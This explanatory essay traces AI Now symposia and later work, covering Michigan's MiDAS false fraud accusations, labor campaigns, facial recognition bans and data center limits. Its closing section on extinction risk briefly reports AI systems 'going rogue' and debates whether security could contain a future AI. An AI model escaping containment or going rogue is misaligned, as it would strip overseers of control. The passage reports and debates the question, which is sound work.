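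For the third panel, Crawford interviewed Jennifer Lord, a civil rights attorney who was suing Michigan over MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The state's unemployment agency had used this automated decision system since October 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to the talk, the state had fired its entire fraud detection division. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette describes a plan to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

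Many false accusations arose because the agency spread wages evenly across each quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a person's right to benefits depended on what they earned each week. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the average came to $600 a week. That person would seem to have hidden $600 of income in each of the seven weeks without work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of one group of reversed findings to such averaging.

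The system also asked claimants to explain discrepancies by choosing from a list of answers. One was "I needed the money", and choosing it could lead to an accusation of fraud, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*. Many people never saw the accusation because the agency sent notices to old addresses. Those who did not appeal within 30 days lost the chance to argue their case. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl recalls a client, a disabled veteran, who had received $8,946 in benefits. The state demanded that money back, plus $43,846 in penalties.

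Accounts of MiDAS disagree about its errors partly because the state reviewed the cases in stages. By the end of 2016 it had checked 22,427 of 53,633 computer-flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 percent error rate and the figure of 20,000 people both come from these counts.

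The full review came out in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and covered 62,784 cases that had not gone to appeal:

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
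| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The talk's figure of more than 40,000 false accusations is therefore about right for cases, but its 93 percent applies only to the first batch. Fewer people than that were wrongly accused, because some had more than one case. The state counted 49,910 people in all. If those wrongly accused had about as many cases each as everyone else, there were between 30,000 and 35,000 of them. The state also maintained that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, though without intending fraud.

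The second row of the table shows that nearly half of Michigan's findings were wrong even when staff had taken part. Human review is a popular remedy, and the US Department of Labor now tells states that a person must review such findings, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Staff may have received the harder cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Lord's lawsuit was four years old at the time of the symposium. The lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had received a demand for $19,910. The state seized his tax refund, then concluded that he had been eligible for his benefits and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

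Everyone whose claim succeeded was due more than the state had taken from them. But MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reported that only 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. The state had separately begun refunding $20.8 million after its own review, and lawmakers cut the penalty from 400 percent of the disputed benefits to 100 percent. Even so, Kohl reported in 2024 that the state was still taking wages from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

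### Warehouse workers, drivers and Google employees

Whittaker led the last panel, on labor, three months after leaving Google. She had joined the protests over Project Maven and helped organize the walkout of 1 November 2018. About 20,000 Google employees stopped work that day to protest a reported $90 million exit package for an executive accused of sexual misconduct. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration, and in 2019 it extended the change to other disputes.

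In April 2019 Whittaker told colleagues that Google had retaliated against her and that she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating, and she left in July.

The panelists organized very different workers. Abdi Muse ran the Awood Center, near Minneapolis, which worked with Amazon warehouse employees, many of them Somali immigrants. The workers wanted lighter workloads during Ramadan and time to pray. In 2018 they got Amazon to negotiate and won some concessions, which was a first, according to the talk. In 2023 Minnesota passed a law requiring warehouses to tell workers their quotas and banning quotas that leave no time for meals, toilet breaks or prayer.

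Bhairavi Desai headed the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had more than 21,000 members. In 2018 New York City had capped the number of ride-hailing cars and approved minimum pay for app drivers. The alliance had complained for years that Uber and Lyft improperly deducted money from drivers' pay. In 2023 the companies agreed to pay $328 million to settle an investigation by the state's attorney general.

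Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Hastings, had worked with drivers in California, where the governor had signed AB-5 two weeks earlier. The talk called the law "an enormous victory" that required app-based companies to give drivers the full protections of employment. AB-5 actually set a test that treated workers as employees unless the company could prove that it did not control their work, that the work fell outside its usual business, and that the workers ran independent businesses doing the same kind of work. Uber responded that it was a technology platform and that driving was not its usual business.

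Dubal thought it important to treat drivers as part of tech. One possible reason is that Uber and other ride-hailing companies would then find it much harder to claim that drivers are outside their business. Treating drivers as tech workers also gives them common cause with the engineers whose software sets their pay.

The victory did not last. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to classify their drivers as employees, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The companies and their allies then spent about $200 million promoting Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made app-based drivers independent contractors. It set their minimum pay at 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and completing it, not for time spent waiting for the next one.

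California voters approved the measure in November 2020 with nearly 59 percent of the vote. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. AB-5 still covers many other workers. In October 2025 the governor signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain collectively while they remain contractors.

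### The AI Now 2019 Report and the case for bans

The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) found that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than corporate ethics statements, had been primarily responsible for pressuring companies and governments to limit AI. The Brooklyn case fits this finding well. So does MiDAS, since its vendor recalled that officials talked about switching it off only once it had become a big enough issue in the newspapers. California fits less neatly, because although drivers had campaigned for AB-5, it wrote into law a test that the state's supreme court had adopted in 2018.

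The report called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions such as hiring, insurance pricing and student assessment. The scientific case for a ban was strong. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements do not reliably indicate emotion, since people often feel angry without scowling and scowl for other reasons. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

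The report called for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive areas, including policing, schools and employment, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. The strongest objection is that a ban also stops valuable uses, such as identifying a murderer or finding a missing child, when lawmakers could instead regulate the technology by requiring accuracy tests, a warrant and independent evidence before an arrest. For example, after a false match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020, a legal settlement barred them from arresting people based on a match alone. Lord took a similar view at the symposium. NYU Tandon's *AI Now symposium sends up a warning on harmful AI* (2019) quotes her as calling it "naïve" to think such a useful technology could be limited. She wanted it to be safe and accountable.

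Supporters of bans reply that rules work only if users obey them, and the sheriff's office in Oregon had ignored Amazon's recommended threshold. They also point to harms that more accurate software would not prevent. In June 2026, Guerrero reports, hackers broke into the systems of Madison Square Garden, a New York arena that scans visitors' faces. They published 45 gigabytes of data, including facial recognition records and surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors.

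But police can also get around bans. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring departments to run searches that their own cities prohibited. The case for a ban is strongest where the benefit is small and other methods work, such as at the door of an apartment building, and weakest in investigations of serious crimes.

In New York City, the debate has moved on to shops and arenas. By August 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and a majority of the council supported a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, has renewed its call for a ban in places open to the public.

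## Why no symposium followed, and what AI Now did instead

The AI Now Institute held no symposium and published no AI Now Report in 2020. It explained the missing report in a short statement, "AI in 2020: A Year to Give Us Pause". The institute wrote that 2020 would not fit its usual "view from above", and that trying to make it fit would take considerable effort and might achieve little. The team also had doubts about critique "produced within an elite university in the global north", and wanted time to work out how to do research in solidarity with the people AI hurts most. The institute would not produce an annual report, "at least not right now".

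The statement does not mention the symposium or explain why the series ended. The dates make some explanations more plausible than others.

### Three possible reasons

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the lack of a symposium in 2020, but closures cannot account for its absence in 2022 or later, since Broadway's theaters were reopening by September 2021. New York State banned gatherings of 500 or more people in March 2020, and the 2019 symposium had drawn 800. The organizers could still have moved the 2020 event online, as the large AI research conference NeurIPS did that December.

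The doubts in the statement apply more to the year-in-review talk than to the panels. The talk was a view from above, given by two researchers on a university stage. The 2019 panels included tenants and warehouse organizers and were already close to what the statement called for. If these doubts had been the main reason no symposium followed, AI Now could have dropped the talk and kept the panels. The doubts also did not stop the institute from returning to broad reports in 2023.

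The institute's leadership also changed. Andrea Nill Sánchez was the incoming executive director in October 2019. In November 2021 Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now as advisers on AI. The institute became independent of NYU in mid-2022, which also separated it from the university's theater. That September Whittaker became president of Signal, the nonprofit behind the messaging app. The institute no longer lists Crawford among its staff or advisers.

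Most of these changes came too late to explain why there was no symposium in 2020, but they could explain why none followed after theaters reopened. The likeliest explanation, though it is a guess based on the timing, is that the pandemic stopped the 2020 symposium, and by the time a large audience could meet again, the people who had chaired the series were busy elsewhere. Dropping the report may also have removed some of the reason for the event, since the two had been parts of one yearly routine.

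### From NYU to policy work

The FTC enforces American consumer protection and competition law, so the 2021 appointments put AI Now's leaders in an agency with power over the companies they had criticized. In August 2022 the commission took a first step toward rules on commercial surveillance, one of the institute's main concerns, but it never finished them.

Kak and Myers West now run the institute as co-executive directors, with Whittaker as chief advisor. It describes itself as a policy research institute that looks for "actionable policy windows", or moments when governments might act. Its fellows work on data centers, healthcare, national security and European policy. One of them, Katie Wells, has studied companies that apply Uber's model to nursing, which involves the same issue of independent contracting that drivers raised at the 2019 symposium.

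The AI Now Institute does not accept money from corporate donors, including technology companies. Foundations pay for its work, and it says their grants are generally not tied to particular projects. In 2016, by contrast, research groups at Google and Microsoft supported the first symposium. Foundation money may still come from technology fortunes, as part of the funding for the 2017 event did.

### The reports of 2023 and 2025

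In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kak and Myers West published *Confronting Tech Power*, the institute's first broad survey since 2019. They argued that the main problem with AI was the concentration of power in a few companies. These companies had the most data and computing power, and could present themselves as national assets in the rivalry with China, which made governments reluctant to restrain them.

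The report also reconsidered auditing. In 2017 AI Now had wanted public agencies to open their systems to audits, but Kak and Myers West now warned that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, leave the work of finding harm to people with few resources, and distract from measures that would reduce the companies' power. They wanted companies to have to show that their products do no harm.

New York City's task force had already shown that outside reviewers can do little when an agency withholds information. But audits did improve face software. They can get a company to fix a measurable fault, though they are much less useful for addressing the company's size.

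The claim about concentration needed some revision in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company outside the established technology giants, released a model that was close to the best American ones, which showed that the leading American companies could not keep everyone else out. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at less than $6 million, but that figure left out research, staff and the purchase of chips, so it did not show that anyone could compete cheaply.

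Kak, Myers West and Kate Brennan published *Artificial Power* in June 2025. *Artificial Power* argued that the public should treat AI as a fight over power, not progress. It also criticized the "mythology" of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work, and argued that companies used the promise of such a system to dismiss objections to its drawbacks. AI has become much more capable since then, and "mythology" now seems the wrong word for the technology itself. The criticism of the companies can still hold, because they can use even a realistic promise to dismiss objections.

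The institute was also changing its view of how policy gets made. In an interview that the institute excerpted on its website, Kak acknowledged that it had been "quite focused" on government policy. Kak now thought those efforts would fail unless people built power from below, which required them to see AI as something that affects their material lives. The 2019 symposium had presented much the same idea.

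In July 2025 more than 90 organizations launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose the AI plan that President Trump was about to release. The coalition included the AI Now Institute, unions, climate groups and consumer advocates. Two speakers at the 2018 symposium had founded member groups. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Kevin De Liban founded TechTonic Justice after leaving Legal Aid of Arkansas.

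Despite its name, the plan was mostly a statement of shared aims and left the detailed proposals to the member organizations. This made it easier for so many groups to sign but gave lawmakers little to adopt. The White House released its own plan on 23 July as scheduled.

Opponents of the industry had won a clearer victory earlier that month, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

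### The People's AI Assembly

On 19 October 2026 AI Now again held a large public evening event in New York, co-hosted by More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization that makes videos about workers and corporate power. The registration page, AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, includes the line "Paid for by More Perfect Union Events".

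The assembly took place at Webster Hall, a concert venue. The entry line went around the block, and the crowd filled the balconies. The audience was probably larger than at the last symposium, since the main room holds about 1,400 people and the Skirball Center about 850.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani appeared in conversation with the actress and comedian Ilana Glazer. Khan, whom Mamdani had picked to lead the city's Economic Development Board, also spoke, as did the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao. Klein later told Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that resistance to AI was really resistance to the power of oligarchs. Astra Taylor, who co-wrote a recent book with Klein and had spoken at the 2018 symposium, joined her for that interview.

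The assembly felt more like a rally than a symposium. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) describes students with signs against data centers, worried parents, and employees of the companies being criticized. The assembly opened with a video of technology executives instead of a year-in-review talk, and the audience booed, loudest at Elon Musk.

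The guests had also changed. Most of the 2019 panelists were not widely known, and they described particular cases. The best-known speakers in 2026 were politicians and authors, who could draw more attention than a tenant from Brownsville but had less firsthand knowledge of how a given system affects people.

Government was also represented on stage again. Officials at the 2016 symposium had been hopeful about AI, but at the assembly the mayor complained of "a complete abdication of federal law". The AI Now Institute's *Press* page lists coverage of the assembly but doesn't connect it to the symposia, and neither does the registration page, so it would be wrong to call the assembly a revival of the series.

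### What Mamdani backed

Glazer asked Mamdani whether he would push Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the state legislature had passed earlier in the year. He said yes. Hochul had already paused some data center projects by executive order, the first statewide moratorium in the country. The bill would go further:

| | Hochul's order | The bill |
|---|---|---|
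| Pauses new projects that use | More than 50 megawatts | More than 20 megawatts |
| Energy and labor standards | None in the pause itself | For data centers using more than 5 megawatts |
| Who can end it | A governor | The legislature, with a new law |

Twenty megawatts is roughly the average electricity use of 17,000 American homes, and 50 megawatts is roughly that of 42,000. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a data center bill, apparently the same one, was still on its way to the governor in early December.

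A limit on data centers does not depend on emissions estimates like the mistaken one in the 2019 talk, because developers have to state how much power a site needs before connecting it to the grid. But companies can build in other states, so a moratorium in New York would probably do more for the state's power grid than for the climate.

Opponents of a moratorium argue that slowing construction would help China overtake the United States. Mamdani replied that talk of an arms race pushes "any of the humanistic concern" aside. That is a fair complaint about the debate, but it does not address whether a slowdown would lose the country its lead. A supporter could have answered more directly that one state's limits would have little effect on the national total.

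In September, Edwards (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, found the mayor alarmed about AI but not very specific about what the city could do. By the assembly, the city had barred pupils up to eighth grade from using AI chatbots in school for a year, and had limited high schools to five pilot programs and lessons in critical thinking. The day after the assembly, Mamdani's administration proposed requiring businesses to quickly connect customers to a person when a chatbot cannot help them, according to Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*. A city can take these modest measures without federal action.

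### The dispute over extinction

AI Now began in 2016 with a near-term focus, and it remains skeptical of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Those warnings gained new attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that almost everyone at the big AI companies believes the technology could kill every human, and that they are doing little to prevent it.

In *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, AI Now's journalist-in-residence Merchant (2026) mentioned the suspicion that such warnings are partly "doom marketing", which makes a product sound powerful by making it sound dangerous. Merchant also asked why companies that believe in even a small chance of extinction keep building. The marketing theory may explain the warnings of some executives, but it poorly explains warnings from someone who has just quit one of these companies.

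Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, made a more technical objection in WIRED that November. According to the institute, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment.

Khlaaf and Myers West had set out the argument in a 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant identify the ways it could fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be, and compare the risk with the level society has agreed to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies and AI safety groups had replaced these methods with vaguer ones, and that speculation about existential risk and an arms race was being used to excuse looser standards for actual systems, including military ones.

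Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had replied to similar objections in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people would behave as intended. He also argued that the chance of catastrophe was not small enough to ignore, and that with so much at stake, governments should not wait for certainty. He rejected the idea that society must choose between preventing such a catastrophe and dealing with AI's present harms.

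Some of the numbers come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Khlaaf's objection is persuasive here, since a poll of opinions is not a risk assessment. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that people use in thousands of settings and that its developer keeps replacing.

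But without those figures, nobody can show that the risk is acceptably low either. A nuclear regulator requires the applicant to show that a reactor is safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it will melt down. The standards Khlaaf recommends would place the same burden on the companies.

Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that developers of the most advanced AI should bear the burden of proof, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. Kak and Myers West had demanded something close to this in 2023. The harder disagreement is over which dangers a company should have to rule out. In October 2026 Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, responded to reports of AI systems going rogue by blaming companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. Someone who shares Bengio's fears could accept that explanation and still worry that standard security would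 not contain a future system.
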